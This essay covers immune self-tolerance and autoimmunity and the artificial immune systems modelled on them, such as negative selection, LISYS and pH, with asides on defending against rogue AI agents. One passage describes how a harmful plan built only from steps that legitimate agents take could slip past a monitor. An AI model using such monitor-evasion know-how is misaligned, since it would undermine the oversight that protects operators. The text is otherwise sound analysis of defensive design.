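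Regulatory T cells restrain other T cells directly. The first hint of them came in 1969, when Yasuaki Nishizuka and Teruyo Sakakura removed the thymus from three-day-old mice. The mice developed autoimmune disease of the ovaries, stomach and thyroid, even though having fewer T cells should have weakened their immunity. In 1995 Shimon Sakaguchi and his colleagues found a reason. They took helper T cells from healthy mice, removed those that carried a surface molecule called CD25, and injected the rest into mice without a thymus. The recipients' immune systems attacked the thyroid, stomach, pancreas, adrenal glands and joints. Recipients that also received the cells carrying CD25 soon afterwards stayed healthy.

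Sorci, Cornet and Faivre (2013), in *Immune Evasion, Immunopathology and the Regulation of the Immune System*, put regulatory cells at 5 to 10 per cent of the T cells in the helper group. These cells suppress nearby cells by touching them, releasing calming signals and using up a growth factor that other T cells need.

Many immunologists doubted Sakaguchi's cells at first. An earlier theory of "suppressor T cells" had collapsed in the 1980s, when sequencing showed that the DNA thought to encode their key molecules did not exist. CD25 was also an imperfect marker, because ordinary T cells carry some of it when active. Research on the scurfy mouse, a mutant strain whose males die of severe autoimmune disease, led to a better marker. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell traced the disease to a gene in which two extra letters of DNA cut the protein short. They named it Foxp3 (FOXP3 in humans). Adding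 a working copy protected the mice. Sakaguchi's team then showed that the gene was active specifically in regulatory T cells and could turn ordinary helper T cells into regulatory ones. Brunkow, Ramsdell and Sakaguchi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize.

Checkpoint molecules restrain T cells that have already begun to respond. CTLA-4 appears on a T cell after activation and binds CD80 and CD86 more tightly than CD28 does, so it takes away the co-stimulation that started the response. PD-1 works mostly later, in the tissue under attack. Inflammation causes cells there to display PD-L1, which binds PD-1 and weakens the T cells that carry it, so the restraint increases as the attack intensifies. Many tumours also display PD-L1 and so escape T cells that would otherwise destroy them.

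### Three models of what triggers an attack

Immunologists agree on most of these mechanisms but have argued for decades about what the immune system responds to. The virologist Macfarlane Burnet proposed that it attacks whatever is not self, and that it acquires tolerance of self early in life. He and Frank Fenner predicted in 1949 that an animal given foreign cells as an embryo would accept them later. Ray Owen had already found that twin calves that had shared a blood supply in the womb tolerated each other's blood cells. In 1953 Peter Medawar's group injected mouse foetuses with cells from another strain. After birth the mice accepted skin grafts from that strain but rejected grafts from an unrelated one.

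Burnet's model does not easily explain why the body tolerates foreign things such as food, gut bacteria and, in pregnancy, a foetus with half its genes from the father. The idea that the immune system learns tolerance during a special period early in life has also weakened. In 1996, John Ridge, Ephraim Fuchs and Polly Matzinger showed in *Neonatal Tolerance Revisited* that newborn mice mounted an immune response to foreign cells if the injection contained enough effective antigen-presenting cells. The age of the mouse seemed to matter less than whether its T cells received co-stimulation.

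Purified foreign proteins often provoke no immune response unless an experimenter mixes them with something like killed bacteria, a fact that the American immunologist Charles Janeway called his field's "dirty little secret". In *Approaching the Asymptote?* (1989), he proposed that antigen-presenting cells have receptors for molecular patterns common to microbes, and give co-stimulation only when these receptors detect such patterns. The immune system would then attack non-self that also looks infectious. Researchers found such receptors in the following decade, which strongly supports his prediction. However, a recipient's immune system will still reject a transplanted kidney that is free of microbes. Harmless gut bacteria carry the same patterns as dangerous ones, so the patterns alone cannot explain why the body tolerates the harmless ones.

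In *Tolerance, Danger, and the Extended Family* (1994), Matzinger proposed the danger model, in which damage triggers the immune response. Burst cells release DNA, uric acid and other substances that healthy cells keep inside, and these activate antigen-presenting cells. On this view, the body tolerates a foetus because the foetus does no damage, and rejects a transplanted kidney because surgery injures tissue. Bingaman and colleagues tested the second claim in *Vigorous Allograft Rejection in the Absence of Danger* (2000). They let grafts heal in mice that had no T cells, then supplied T cells, and the mice still rejected the grafts. Critics also object that "danger" is hard to define except as whatever provokes an immune response, which would make the model impossible to refute.

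Most immunologists now draw on all three models. Each model proposes a different trigger for attack, and each trigger leads to different mistakes, in computer defences as well as in bodies. A computer defence that attacks everything unfamiliar will attack harmless programs it has not seen before. One that matches known bad patterns leaves most unfamiliar programs alone but attacks harmless programs that share a pattern with a threat. One that waits for damage makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, but it starts late and may attack whatever is near the damage.

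### People born without a restraint

A person who inherits two faulty copies of the gene AIRE develops the rare disease autoimmune polyendocrine syndrome type 1 (APS-1). Without the protein AIRE encodes, the thymus does not show young T cells many organ-specific proteins, and T cells that recognise those proteins survive. These cells typically destroy the adrenal glands and the parathyroid glands, which control calcium, and often damage other organs. This is autoimmunity in the strict sense, caused by the immune system's missing information about the body's own proteins.

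APS-1 also makes people vulnerable to infection. Most people with the disease have persistent thrush, a yeast infection, because their immune systems make antibodies against the signalling proteins that organise the defence against yeast. *Understanding immunity* (Zach and Greslehner, 2023) gives a comparable example, in which antibodies destroy a person's neutrophils, a common type of white blood cell, and so expose them to bacterial infection. Autoimmunity can therefore weaken the body's defences as well as harm what they protect. A counter-rogue defence that quarantined its operator's own monitoring agents would likewise weaken itself.

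Boys who inherit a faulty FOXP3 gene develop IPEX, a syndrome that kills most of them in early childhood unless they receive a stem cell transplant. Their thymus still deletes self-reactive T cells, and their T cells still need co-stimulation, but they lack working regulatory T cells. They develop diabetes, thyroid disease and severe inflammation of the gut, and many also have eczema and food allergies. Losing this one restraint thus causes the immune system to attack both the body's own tissues and harmless foreign substances.

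These two diseases show that the body's restraints on immunity cannot simply substitute for one another. Patients who lack one still have the other, but it does not make up for the loss. IPEX also shows why it is misleading to describe immune systems as strong or weak. Doctors class it as an immunodeficiency, as Zach and Greslehner point out, although the missing part restrains the immune response.

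Barber, Wherry and colleagues (2006), in *Restoring Function in Exhausted CD8 T Cells During Chronic Viral Infection*, describe a case of immunopathology in mice. They infected mice with a virus that normally persists for months without killing them. Mice bred without PD-L1 died from the damage their own T cells did. The T cells correctly killed infected cells, but the mice could not survive losing so many. Normal mice survive because PD-1 suppresses part of their T cells' response, which leaves the virus in place.

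### Cancer drugs that release the brakes

Since 2011 doctors have treated cancer with antibodies that block checkpoint molecules, which restrain T cells. Ipilimumab blocks CTLA-4 and nivolumab blocks PD-1. A tumour consists of the patient's own cells with a limited number of changes, so the T cells that can recognise it are often restrained. These drugs provide the best measurements of what happens when doctors deliberately loosen a restraint on the human immune system.

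The CheckMate 067 trial randomly assigned 945 previously untreated patients with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, to nivolumab, ipilimumab or both. It used placebos so that neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment. *Long-Term Outcomes With Nivolumab Plus Ipilimumab or Nivolumab Alone Versus Ipilimumab* (Wolchok, Chiarion-Sileni and colleagues, 2021) describes this design and provides the survival figures below. The figures for side effects come from the ten-year results reported by Applied Clinical Trials (2024). Severe side effects are those that doctors judged to be caused by the treatment and graded 3 (severe) or 4 (life-threatening).

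| Treatment | Severe side effects | Median survival | Alive at 6.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipilimumab (blocks CTLA-4) | 29.6% | 19.9 months | 23% |
| Nivolumab (blocks PD-1) | 24.6% | 36.9 months | 42% |
| Both | 62.6% | 72.1 months | 49% |

If the two drugs harmed patients independently, about 47 per cent of those who took both would have had a severe side effect. The actual figure was 62.6 per cent, even though these patients started on a third of the usual dose of nivolumab. Each checkpoint probably limits some of the harm caused by blocking the other. This is only an inference, because the trial had no untreated group and was not designed to compare the combination with nivolumab alone.

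*Delayed and Concurrent Stereotactic Radiosurgery in Immunotherapy-Naïve Melanoma Brain Metastases* notes that the most common severe effects were diarrhoea, inflammation of the colon and a raised liver enzyme. In an early analysis of the trial, 38.3 per cent of patients on the combination stopped treatment because of side effects. Most of this harm is autoimmunity, because T cells attack healthy organs. Some of the inflammation in the colon may instead be a response to gut bacteria, which would make it closer to allergy. Patients on nivolumab can also develop vitiligo, the loss of pigment from patches of skin, because melanomas share proteins with healthy pigment cells. A defence against AI agents that have drifted from their instructions would face a similar difficulty.

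For most of these patients, the drugs were still worth taking. Wolchok and colleagues put typical survival with advanced melanoma a decade earlier at eight months. James Larkin, one of the investigators, told OncLive (2024) that patients with severe side effects were, if anything, less likely than average to have died of melanoma after ten years. That comparison makes the side effects look somewhat better than they should, because patients who die early have less time to develop them. The same side effects would be unacceptable in healthy people, but accepting them in these patients fits the rule from detection theory that a defender should tolerate more false attacks when a threat is certain to be present and missing it is deadly.

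### The TGN1412 trial

In March 2006 a research company at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412. It activates T cells by binding CD28, the receptor for co-stimulation, whether or not the cells have recognised an antigen. The manufacturer, TeGenero, hoped it would mainly multiply regulatory T cells, as a similar antibody had done in rats, and so treat autoimmune disease.

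Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues reported in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (2006) that all six men given the antibody had headaches, nausea and falling blood pressure within 90 minutes. T cells throughout their bodies were releasing enough cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use as signals, to damage the lungs and kidneys. Within 16 hours the men were critically ill. All survived, two of them after long periods of organ support.

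This was a malfunction rather than autoimmunity or immunopathology, because a drug had activated the T cells without the antigen recognition they normally require. The episode shows how much the body depends on keeping recognition separate from co-stimulation, the second signal that permits a T cell to respond. A self-reactive T cell without co-stimulation does little harm, but a signal that bypasses recognition can activate millions of cells that have no target.

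The dose was one five-hundredth of the amount that monkeys had tolerated. Eastwood and colleagues (2010) later traced the harm to a class of long-lived T cells that carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys used for the safety tests. In a later trial, volunteers took the same antibody at a small fraction of the original dose, and it activated regulatory T cells without a cytokine storm. In the original trial, the organisers had given the drug to all six men about ten minutes apart, so all had received it before the first fell seriously ill. European regulators afterwards advised companies to leave a longer interval between the first volunteers, a precaution that does not depend on understanding the drug.

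### Infections that resemble the body

Infection can turn harmless self-reactive cells into dangerous ones. In what immunologists call molecular mimicry, a microbe's protein resembles one of the body's own, so a T or B cell that recognises the microbe's protein may also recognise the body's. The infection also supplies the co-stimulation whose absence normally restrains such cells. The clearest human case is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that can follow food poisoning with the bacterium *Campylobacter jejuni*. Molecules on the bacterium's surface resemble molecules on human nerves, so antibodies against the bacterium also attack the nerves.

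Multiple sclerosis, in which immune cells damage the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord, may be a more common example. In *Longitudinal Analysis Reveals High Prevalence of Epstein-Barr Virus Associated with Multiple Sclerosis*, Bjornevik, Cortese and colleagues (2022) used blood samples that the US military had collected from more than 10 million people. Of the 801 people with suitable samples who developed the disease, all but one had caught Epstein-Barr virus, which causes glandular fever. The risk rose about 32-fold after infection with Epstein-Barr virus, but did not rise after infection with another common virus that spreads in a similar way. This is strong evidence that the virus helps to cause the disease, but it does not show how.

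Mimicry is one candidate explanation for how Epstein-Barr virus might contribute to multiple sclerosis. *Clonally Expanded B Cells in Multiple Sclerosis Bind EBV EBNA1 and GlialCAM* (Lanz, Brewer and colleagues, 2022) reports an antibody from patients' spinal fluid that binds both a protein of the virus and a protein of the brain's supporting cells. Immunising mice with the viral fragment made a similar disease worse. Only about a quarter of patients have antibodies of this kind, so mimicry of this particular protein cannot be the whole explanation. The virus also lives in B cells for life and might disturb them directly. About 95 per cent of adults carry it but far fewer than 1 per cent have multiple sclerosis, so other restraints usually contain its effects.

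Sorci and colleagues suggested that pathogens might gain from mimicking host proteins because a body that tolerates its own proteins will also tolerate a copy, but they found very little direct evidence that mimicry evolved for this purpose. Mimicry can harm the host by letting the pathogen survive if tolerance holds or, if tolerance breaks, by causing an immune response that also hits the tissue the pathogen resembles. Imitation by rogue agents could therefore do more than hide them, because a defence that had learned to recognise one by a feature it shared with legitimate agents would attack those as well.

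### Did plague leave Europeans with more immune disease?

Genes that cause autoimmune disease may have survived natural selection because they once protected people from infection. In *Evolution of Immune Genes Is Associated with the Black Death*, Klunk, Vilgalys and colleagues (2022) compared DNA from people buried in London and Denmark before, during and after the plague of the 1340s. One version of ERAP2, a gene that helps cells prepare protein fragments for display to T cells, became more common. They estimated that people with two copies of this version were about 40 per cent more likely to survive than people with none, and found that immune cells with it controlled plague bacteria better in the laboratory. Today the same version raises the risk of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut.

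Other geneticists dispute the central claim. In *Insufficient Evidence for Natural Selection Associated with the Black Death*, Barton, Santander and colleagues (2023) re-examined the data and argued that the change in ERAP2 was no larger than chance could produce, given the small samples and degraded DNA. Hui, Scheib and colleagues (2024) studied burials in Cambridgeshire from before and after the plague and found no unusual change in immune genes. The laboratory result and the link with Crohn's disease may both be sound, but neither shows that plague made the gene more common. Crohn's disease is also an awkward example of autoimmunity, because much of the immune response appears to target gut bacteria.

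### Bacteria that cut their own DNA

A tradeoff between protection and self-harm is easier to look for in bacteria, because researchers can switch a single defence on or off and measure the effects. Many bacteria defend themselves from viruses with restriction-modification systems, which use two enzymes. One adds a chemical tag to short sequences in the bacterium's DNA. The other cuts the same sequences wherever they are untagged, as they usually are in the DNA of an invading virus. Each time a bacterium copies its DNA, the new strand is untagged for a while, which puts the cell's own DNA at risk of being cut.

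Pleska, Qian and colleagues (2016), in *Bacterial autoimmunity due to a restriction-modification system*, were the first to directly observe a bacterium's defence system attacking its own DNA. They compared two such systems from the gut bacterium *E. coli*, EcoRI and EcoRV, using cells with an added gene that made them glow when they began emergency DNA repair. In a doctoral thesis, Pleska (2017) reports that about 0.57 per cent of ordinary cells were repairing damage at any time, compared with 0.91 per cent of cells with EcoRI. EcoRV had no measurable effect, although it could cut the genome at 1,888 sites, compared with 599 for EcoRI.

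The difference arose because EcoRI was more likely than EcoRV to cut an untagged site before the tagging enzyme reached it. This made EcoRI more effective against viruses per site, but also more harmful to the cell. Two systems are too few to establish a general rule, but the *E. coli* genome offers some support. It has only half as many EcoRI sites as expected by chance, possibly because selection gradually removed sites where the enzyme could do damage.

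The same rate of mistaken attacks could be almost harmless or distinctly harmful, depending on the cell's ability to recover. Cells with EcoRI grew normally when they had plenty of nutrients, because they repaired the cuts and went on dividing. When nutrients were scarce, they grew more slowly than competitors without the cutting enzyme. In a strain that could not repair its DNA, EcoRI increased the population's doubling time by about 6 per cent.

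A mathematical model of these systems suggests that the tradeoff is not a law of nature. Ruess, Pleška and colleagues (2019), in *Molecular noise of innate immunity shapes bacteria-phage ecologies*, let *r* be the activity of the cutting enzyme and *m* that of the tagging enzyme. A virus with *N* sites escapes if the bacterium tags every one before cutting any:

escape probability = (*m*/(*r* + *m*))^*N*

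If one site in ten is tagged before it can be cut, a virus with five sites has a one in 100,000 chance of escaping. More tagging protects the bacterium's own DNA but also helps viruses escape. Ruess and colleagues found that a cell could, in principle, reduce both self-damage and viral escape towards zero by making ever more of both enzymes, provided that cutting increased faster than tagging. This works because a newly copied site keeps the tag on its old strand, and the cutting enzyme acts only when both strands are untagged. The tradeoff returns once the model includes the burden of making the enzymes, and in this system, at least, that burden limits accuracy.

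Bacteria also restrain their defences when the risk of a mistake rises. *Multigenerational proteolytic inactivation of restriction* reports that the DNA of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* loses some of its tags when the cells multiply above 41°C. The cells then destroy their own cutting enzyme, giving up part of their protection for a while rather than relying on tags that no longer identify the self. According to *RecA-dependent or independent recombination of plasmid DNA generates a conflict*, bacteria switch on many antiviral genes only when cells are crowded and viruses spread easily, and can lose these genes when viruses are absent.

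Two further findings concern harmless events that look like threats. A cell that loses the genes for a restriction-modification system stops making both enzymes, but some of the cutting enzyme remains after the tags run out, and it kills the cell's descendants. *Base-excision restriction enzymes* compares this to addiction, since the bacterium can no longer safely lose the defence. Govande, Ramsey and colleagues (2026) found in *RecBCD Prevents Bacterial Autoimmunity by Clearing Self-DNA Ends Produced During Replication Termination* that ordinary DNA copying leaves loose ends that can trigger an antiviral system called OLD. An enzyme normally clears these ends away, but when it fails, OLD cuts up molecules that the cell needs to make proteins. Damage is therefore an imperfect sign of danger even in a single cell, because healthy activity produces some of the same loose ends.

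### How common autoimmune disease is

The two largest recent counts suggest that between one person in 20 and one in ten has an autoimmune disease. Conrad, Misra and colleagues (2023) examined the health records of 22 million people in the United Kingdom and found that about 10 per cent had at least one of 19 autoimmune diseases, including 13 per cent of women and 7 per cent of men. Abend and colleagues (2025) looked for 105 diseases in the records of six American health systems and estimated that 4.6 per cent of people in the United States, or more than 15 million, have at least one. The American figure is lower despite the longer list, partly because Abend and colleagues required at least two diagnoses some time apart. The lists also differ; the British one, for example, included psoriasis, a common disease that not every immunologist would class as autoimmune.

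The higher figure for women is consistent with the more sensitive immune response to pathogens in female mammals, which Metcalf and Graham's model tried to explain. Hormones and the second X chromosome also contribute to the difference.

These percentages count people with lasting disease, not mistaken attacks, so they are not false-positive rates. A person has several hundred billion T cells, which check other cells continuously for decades, so the error rate per inspection must be tiny. Most mistakes probably do no noticeable harm, because other restraints stop them or the tissue heals. Autoimmune disease occurs when a mistake persists, and it is hard to stop because the target is part of the body and keeps supplying the antigen.

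The frequency of autoimmune disease also changes with the environment. Sorci and colleagues describe a steep rise in some autoimmune diseases in wealthy countries, although Conrad and colleagues found that new cases of the 19 diseases they studied, taken together, rose by only about 4 per cent between the early 2000s and the late 2010s. One proposed cause is the loss of parasitic worms, which survive by suppressing their hosts' immune responses. Infecting diabetes-prone mice with a parasitic flatworm prevents the disease. In people, early trials of pig whipworm eggs for inflammatory bowel disease were promising, but a larger trial in Crohn's disease found no benefit over a placebo.

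### From bodies to other defences

The human immune system and a bacterium's pair of defensive enzymes have almost no machinery in common, yet both can attack the self. This is stronger evidence of a general problem than more examples of human disease would be, because it makes it unlikely that autoimmunity is peculiar to T cells. Both systems have a destructive response that depends on an imperfect sign of identity. So would a defence against rogue AI that destroys or cuts off whatever fails a test of identity or behaviour.

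In these cases, recognition errors did lasting damage mainly when another restraint was missing or when an infection or a drug had overridden it. This suggests examining what happens after a false positive as well as how often a detector produces one, including whether the defence needs a separate reason to act and whether the target can recover. The TGN1412 trial also shows that tests can miss the one component that matters, and that the order in which people are exposed can limit the damage when tests miss it.

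The 5 to 10 per cent rate of autoimmune disease in people does not imply that a similar share of AI agents would be wrongly attacked, or that a similar share of companies would have a defence that attacked them. The human rate is a result of evolution, which favoured bodies that left more offspring. A disease that begins at 60 has little effect on how many offspring a person leaves, however much suffering it causes. Losing individual cells also has little effect, because the body usually makes more. The thymus can therefore discard the great majority of the T cells that begin to develop there, and a killer T cell can destroy a healthy cell by mistake, but a company cannot treat its customers' agents as replaceable in this way.

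Much of the evidence about restraints also comes from inbred laboratory mice and from people in rich countries, and Sorci and colleagues caution that both may live in conditions unlike those in which immune systems evolved. Removing Foxp3 from a mouse shows what the gene does, but not how often the restraint fails in animals that have the gene. Likewise, finding out how often a computer defence's restraints fail requires measurements of systems in ordinary use.

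## Computer experiments with artificial immune systems

In the 1990s computer scientists began to write programs, called artificial immune systems, that detect or respond to threats using methods borrowed from immunology. According to *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (Kim, Bentley and colleagues, 2008), the approach attracted researchers partly because the human immune system protects the body so well without central direction. Much of the early work came from Stephanie Forrest's group at the University of New Mexico. The group published its designs, settings and false alarms in detail, so readers can trace how a computer defence comes to attack the system it protects.

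### Negative selection as an algorithm

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, copied the way the thymus deletes self-reactive T cells. They wanted to notice when a virus had altered a file. Their program cuts the file into strings of equal length, which together make up the self, and then works as follows:

1. It generates a candidate string at random.
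2. It compares the candidate with every self string and discards it if it matches any of them.
3. It repeats these steps until enough candidates have survived. The survivors are the detectors.
4. It keeps comparing the detectors with the file. A match means that the file has changed.

Two long strings are almost never identical by chance, so a detector that required a perfect match would hardly ever find anything. Forrest and colleagues instead counted two strings as a match if they had the same symbols in at least *r* neighbouring positions. Suppose *r* is 2 and the self consists of 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The candidate 1100 ends in the same two digits as 0000, so the program discards it. The candidate 1101 shares no two neighbouring digits with any self string, so it becomes a detector. If a virus then changes 0111 to 0101, the detector matches the new string in its last three digits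 and reveals the change.

The cost of this method depends on how many candidates the program has to generate. Let P_m be the probability that two random strings match, N_S the number of self strings, and P_f the miss rate, which is the probability that the finished set of detectors fails to notice a random change. Each detector misses a changed string with probability 1 − P_m, so a miss rate of P_f takes about −ln(P_f)/P_m detectors. A candidate survives comparison with the whole self with probability (1 − P_m)^N_S. Dividing the number of detectors by this probability gives the number of candidates:

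candidates = −ln(P_f) / [P_m × (1 − P_m)^N_S]

For strings of *l* binary digits, P_m is roughly 2^(−*r*) × [(*l* − *r*)/2 + 1]. If the strings have 32 digits and *r* is 8, P_m is 13/256, or about 5 per cent. The program then needs about 45 detectors for a miss rate of 10 per cent, however large the file is. If *r* is 11, each detector matches fewer strings, and the program needs about 410. The table shows how many candidates it must generate in each case.

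| Self strings | Candidates if *r* = 8 | Candidates if *r* = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,300 | 720 |
| 200 | 1.5 million | 1,300 |
| 400 | 51 billion | 3,900 |

When *r* is 8, each additional self string eliminates 5 per cent of the surviving candidates, so the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of self strings. Forrest and colleagues checked the formula on random strings. To obtain 46 detectors for 128 self strings, their program generated 34,915 candidates on average, close to the predicted 33,561. The detectors caught 84 per cent of random changes, compared with the predicted 91 per cent.

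More specific detectors avoid the explosion in the number of candidates. That number is smallest when P_m is about 1/N_S, the same rule that emerged for T-cell receptors, and it then grows only in proportion to the size of the self. But as the self grows, the defence needs more detectors and has to compare each of them with more strings.

Protecting real files took far fewer candidate detectors than protecting random ones. One test file, a small program supplied with the operating system DOS, contained 655 self strings. With *r* at 9, the formula predicts that producing ten detectors would take about 100 million candidates, but Forrest and colleagues needed only about 7,300. Those ten detectors caught a virus infection in all 100 trials. The likely reason so few candidates were enough is that self strings in a real program resemble one another and so eliminate many of the same candidates.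 The work of achieving tolerance therefore grows more with the variety of legitimate behaviour than with its volume. A company whose agents all reconcile invoices would be easier to defend in this way than one whose agents do whatever the staff ask.

Negative selection cannot cause a false alarm as long as the file stays the same, because the program has already compared every detector with every self string. Forrest and colleagues therefore recommended it for data that rarely change. Autoimmunity becomes possible when the program learns from an incomplete record of the self or when the self changes afterwards, both of which happen on a computer network.

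### LISYS and the human second signal

In *Immunity by Design*, Hofmeyr and Forrest applied negative selection to a network of 50 computers in their own department. Their system, later known as LISYS, monitored only which computers connected to each other and for what service. It encoded each connection as a 49-bit string and treated the connections that normally occurred as the self.

Because no one could list every legitimate connection in advance, LISYS exposed new detectors to live traffic for a period and deleted any that matched a connection. If a legitimate connection did not occur during that period, a detector that matched it could survive and later raise a false alarm. Hofmeyr and Forrest called this an autoimmune reaction and compared it to what happens when a T cell never meets a certain protein in the thymus.

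In LISYS, a detector had to match ten times before it raised an alarm, and its match count gradually fell back to zero, so occasional unusual connections did not add up to an alarm. Attacks could still trigger one because they tend to produce many unusual connections in a short time. To catch attacks spread over many sources, LISYS temporarily lowered the threshold on a computer when several detectors there began to match.

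The other restraint imitated co-stimulation, with a person providing the second signal. After an alarm, the operator had a day to confirm by email that the connection was hostile. If the operator did not reply, LISYS treated the alarm as false and deleted the detector. A confirmed detector could become a "memory" detector, which lived much longer and needed only one match to raise an alarm.

Hofmeyr and Forrest had the operator confirm genuine alarms rather than report false ones, because an attacker could forge reports of false alarms and so teach LISYS to tolerate an attack. This also saved work, since false alarms were more common than genuine ones and required no reply. The drawback is that if the operator overlooks a genuine alarm, the system loses the detector that raised it.

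Hofmeyr and Forrest trained LISYS on 43 days of recorded traffic and tested it on the next seven. Without a match threshold or human confirmation, it raised 74 false alarms a day. A threshold of ten matches reduced this to eight, and adding human confirmation reduced it to four, or about one for every 6,500 connections. LISYS also detected all eight intrusions in a separate set of recordings. Seven were real incidents, mostly attempts to probe the network for weaknesses, and one was artificial. At four false alarms a day, most alarms would still have been false unless the department was attacked several times a day.

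LISYS would probably have done worse in daily use. Hofmeyr and Forrest had removed about a third of the recorded connections, including those to web servers, because new computers constantly connect to such servers and leave no stable pattern of normal connections. They also assumed that the operator would never confirm a false alarm by mistake. In later simulations, a fuller version of LISYS raised fewer than two false alarms a day and still detected all seven real incidents. However, the simulated traffic was drawn at random from the old recordings, so it included no new kinds of legitimate connection.

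In the simulations, false alarms rose from about two a day to 15 when new detectors trained for half a day instead of four days. A longer period gives rare but legitimate connections more chance to occur, but it also leaves more detectors out of action while they train.

In *Revisiting LISYS*, Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman tested a simpler version on a new network of six computers. They found again that longer training and a threshold of about ten matches reduced false alarms. LISYS detected attacks less well than before, producing clear peaks of alarms for only two attacks in a group of five. It missed the first half of a second group, though it responded strongly to a full scan of the network's services. It missed attacks partly because it examined only the opening message of each connection. Balthrop and colleagues cited an informal estimate that even a perfect detector with so little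 information would catch at most about 40 per cent of common kinds of attack. They, too, simplified web traffic by recording every outgoing web connection as if it went to one machine.

### Slowing suspicious programs

A false alarm in LISYS took up an operator's time but did not cut anyone off. In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) wanted computers to respond to attacks by themselves. They noted that commercial security products could already stop programs and block whole networks, but that operators could not use these features widely because the risk of cutting off a legitimate user was too great.

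Somayaji and Forrest did not expect better detectors to eliminate this risk. New kinds of legitimate behaviour keep appearing, and the same action, such as changing a configuration file, can be legitimate when an administrator does it and hostile when an intruder does. They therefore designed a response that started mildly and became severe only as evidence accumulated.

Their system, pH (short for "process homeostasis"), was a modification of the Linux operating system. It monitored system calls, the requests that a program makes to the core of the operating system when it needs to open a file or start another program. For each program, pH recorded which calls normally came shortly before which others, and it treated a call as anomalous if this pattern was new. Once a program had made at least one anomalous call, pH delayed its subsequent calls according to the number *n* of anomalies among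 the last 128:

delay per call = 2^*n* × 0.04 seconds

The tests used a factor of 0.04 seconds. One anomaly delays each call by 0.08 seconds, which adds up to about ten seconds before the anomaly drops out of the count. Four anomalies delay each call by 0.64 seconds, and 12 delay each call by nearly three minutes. At that point many programs time out, so pH can in effect stop a program without explicitly killing it. It could also block a suspicious program from starting another one.

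Somayaji and Forrest tested pH against three attacks that give an intruder full control of a computer. Two exploited the program that handles remote logins, one through a hidden password and the other by overloading a section of memory. When pH only imposed delays, the intruder still got in, but the connection was very slow. Refusing to start new programs stopped both attacks. This had no effect on the third attack, which used the mail program to exploit a flaw in Linux, but the delays during that attack grew to at least two hours.

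They also installed pH on their own computers, where it slowed several legitimate programs. It delayed a desktop clock and a battery monitor when the user moved windows or switched between desktops. Delaying the X server, the program that controls the display, was more serious because it could freeze the user's whole session or leave the video hardware in an inconsistent state.

The cause was pH's rule for when it had enough data on a program to start delaying it. The rule counted how many calls the program had made since it last did something new. A clock makes so many repetitive calls that it soon passed this test, before pH had recorded all of its normal behaviour. Large programs such as the Netscape web browser kept producing new patterns and seldom passed, so they escaped false attacks but pH did not protect them either.

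The problems became rarer after a few days, as pH learned more and users told it to accept particular programs. Starting and shutting down the X server several times during training prevented most display problems. In his dissertation, *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, Somayaji (2002) reported false alarms as rare as one user intervention every five days. The owner of one computer could tolerate that, but a company with 10,000 computers would face 2,000 interventions a day even at this rate, the best he observed.

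pH uses the strategy of high sensitivity and mild response that did well in Metcalf and Graham's model of immunity. The experience with the X server exposes a weakness in this strategy. A delay of a second or two is mild for a clock, but it can seriously harm a program on which everything else depends. pH based the length of the delay only on how abnormal a program seemed, without accounting for what would happen if the program stopped. A defence that slowed AI agents would need some information about which agents handle payments or medical equipment.

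Somayaji and Forrest also recognised that an attacker could use pH to slow down a program by provoking the program into unusual but harmless behaviour. The better pH was at detecting unusual behaviour, the easier this would be.

### Objections to negative selection

Other researchers doubted that negative selection could cope with realistic traffic. *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (Kim and Bentley, 2001) reported a severe scaling problem. Kim and Bentley described connections in more detail than LISYS did, using strings of 33 symbols with ten possible values each. With *r* at 4, their program failed to produce a single valid detector in a day. With *r* at 9, it produced detectors easily, but each one covered too little. According to the formula for random strings, a detector with *r* at 9 matches only about one string in 44 million, so it would take about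 100 million detectors to reach a miss rate of 10 per cent. Kim and Bentley concluded that negative selection was best used to weed out bad detectors produced by some other method.

Balthrop and colleagues replied that one way of describing traffic and two values of *r* were too little evidence for this conclusion. A detector with *r* at 4 matches roughly 100,000 times as many strings as one with *r* at 9, and Kim and Bentley had tried no values in between. With *r* at 6, the same formula gives about 91,000 detectors, a large but feasible number. Balthrop and colleagues also objected that the recordings covered only about 16 minutes, too short a time to establish what was normal. Their reply shows that the failure depended partly on the settings, but not that any setting would have worked well on traffic so varied.

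Better algorithms had removed much of the computational burden before this dispute began. In 1996 Patrik D'haeseleer, Forrest and Paul Helman showed that when the self is fixed, a program can construct valid detectors directly instead of guessing and discarding, in time proportional to the size of the self. Michael Elberfeld and Johannes Textor later showed that a program could produce the same classifications efficiently without listing the detectors. These methods reduce the computation needed for tolerance, but they do not reduce false alarms, which arise from legitimate behaviour missing from the training data.

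Stibor and colleagues made a broader objection in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space* (2005). They argued from theory and experiment that computer scientists had copied negative selection from biology too naively and that it was unsuitable for detecting network intrusions.

In the small example above, the string 1000 does not belong to the self, but no valid detector can find it. Each pair of neighbouring digits in 1000 also appears in the same position in some self string, so any detector that matched 1000 would also match the self, and the program would discard it. Researchers call such strings holes. The miss rate in the formula applies to random changes, but an attacker can look for holes on purpose. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged in 1994 that a virus assembled from pieces of the protected program would escape detection, though they thought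 it would be hard to make one.

Hofmeyr and Forrest reduced the problem by having each computer rearrange the digits of every string in its own random order before looking for matches, so a hole on one computer was usually not a hole on another. This raised the average share of connections that LISYS detected during an intrusion from 28 to 43 per cent, and LISYS detected all eight intrusions instead of seven. For AI agents, the equivalent of a hole would be a harmful plan in which every short sequence of steps is one that legitimate agents also take. Several monitors that divided an agent's work in different ways might catch a plan that a single monitor would miss.

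### Algorithms that look for danger

Some researchers dropped the assumption that anything unfamiliar is hostile. Julie Greensmith, Uwe Aickelin and others developed the dendritic cell algorithm, which applies the danger model of immunity to computers. Dendritic cells are antigen-presenting cells that collect protein fragments from tissue and detect signs of whether the tissue is healthy.

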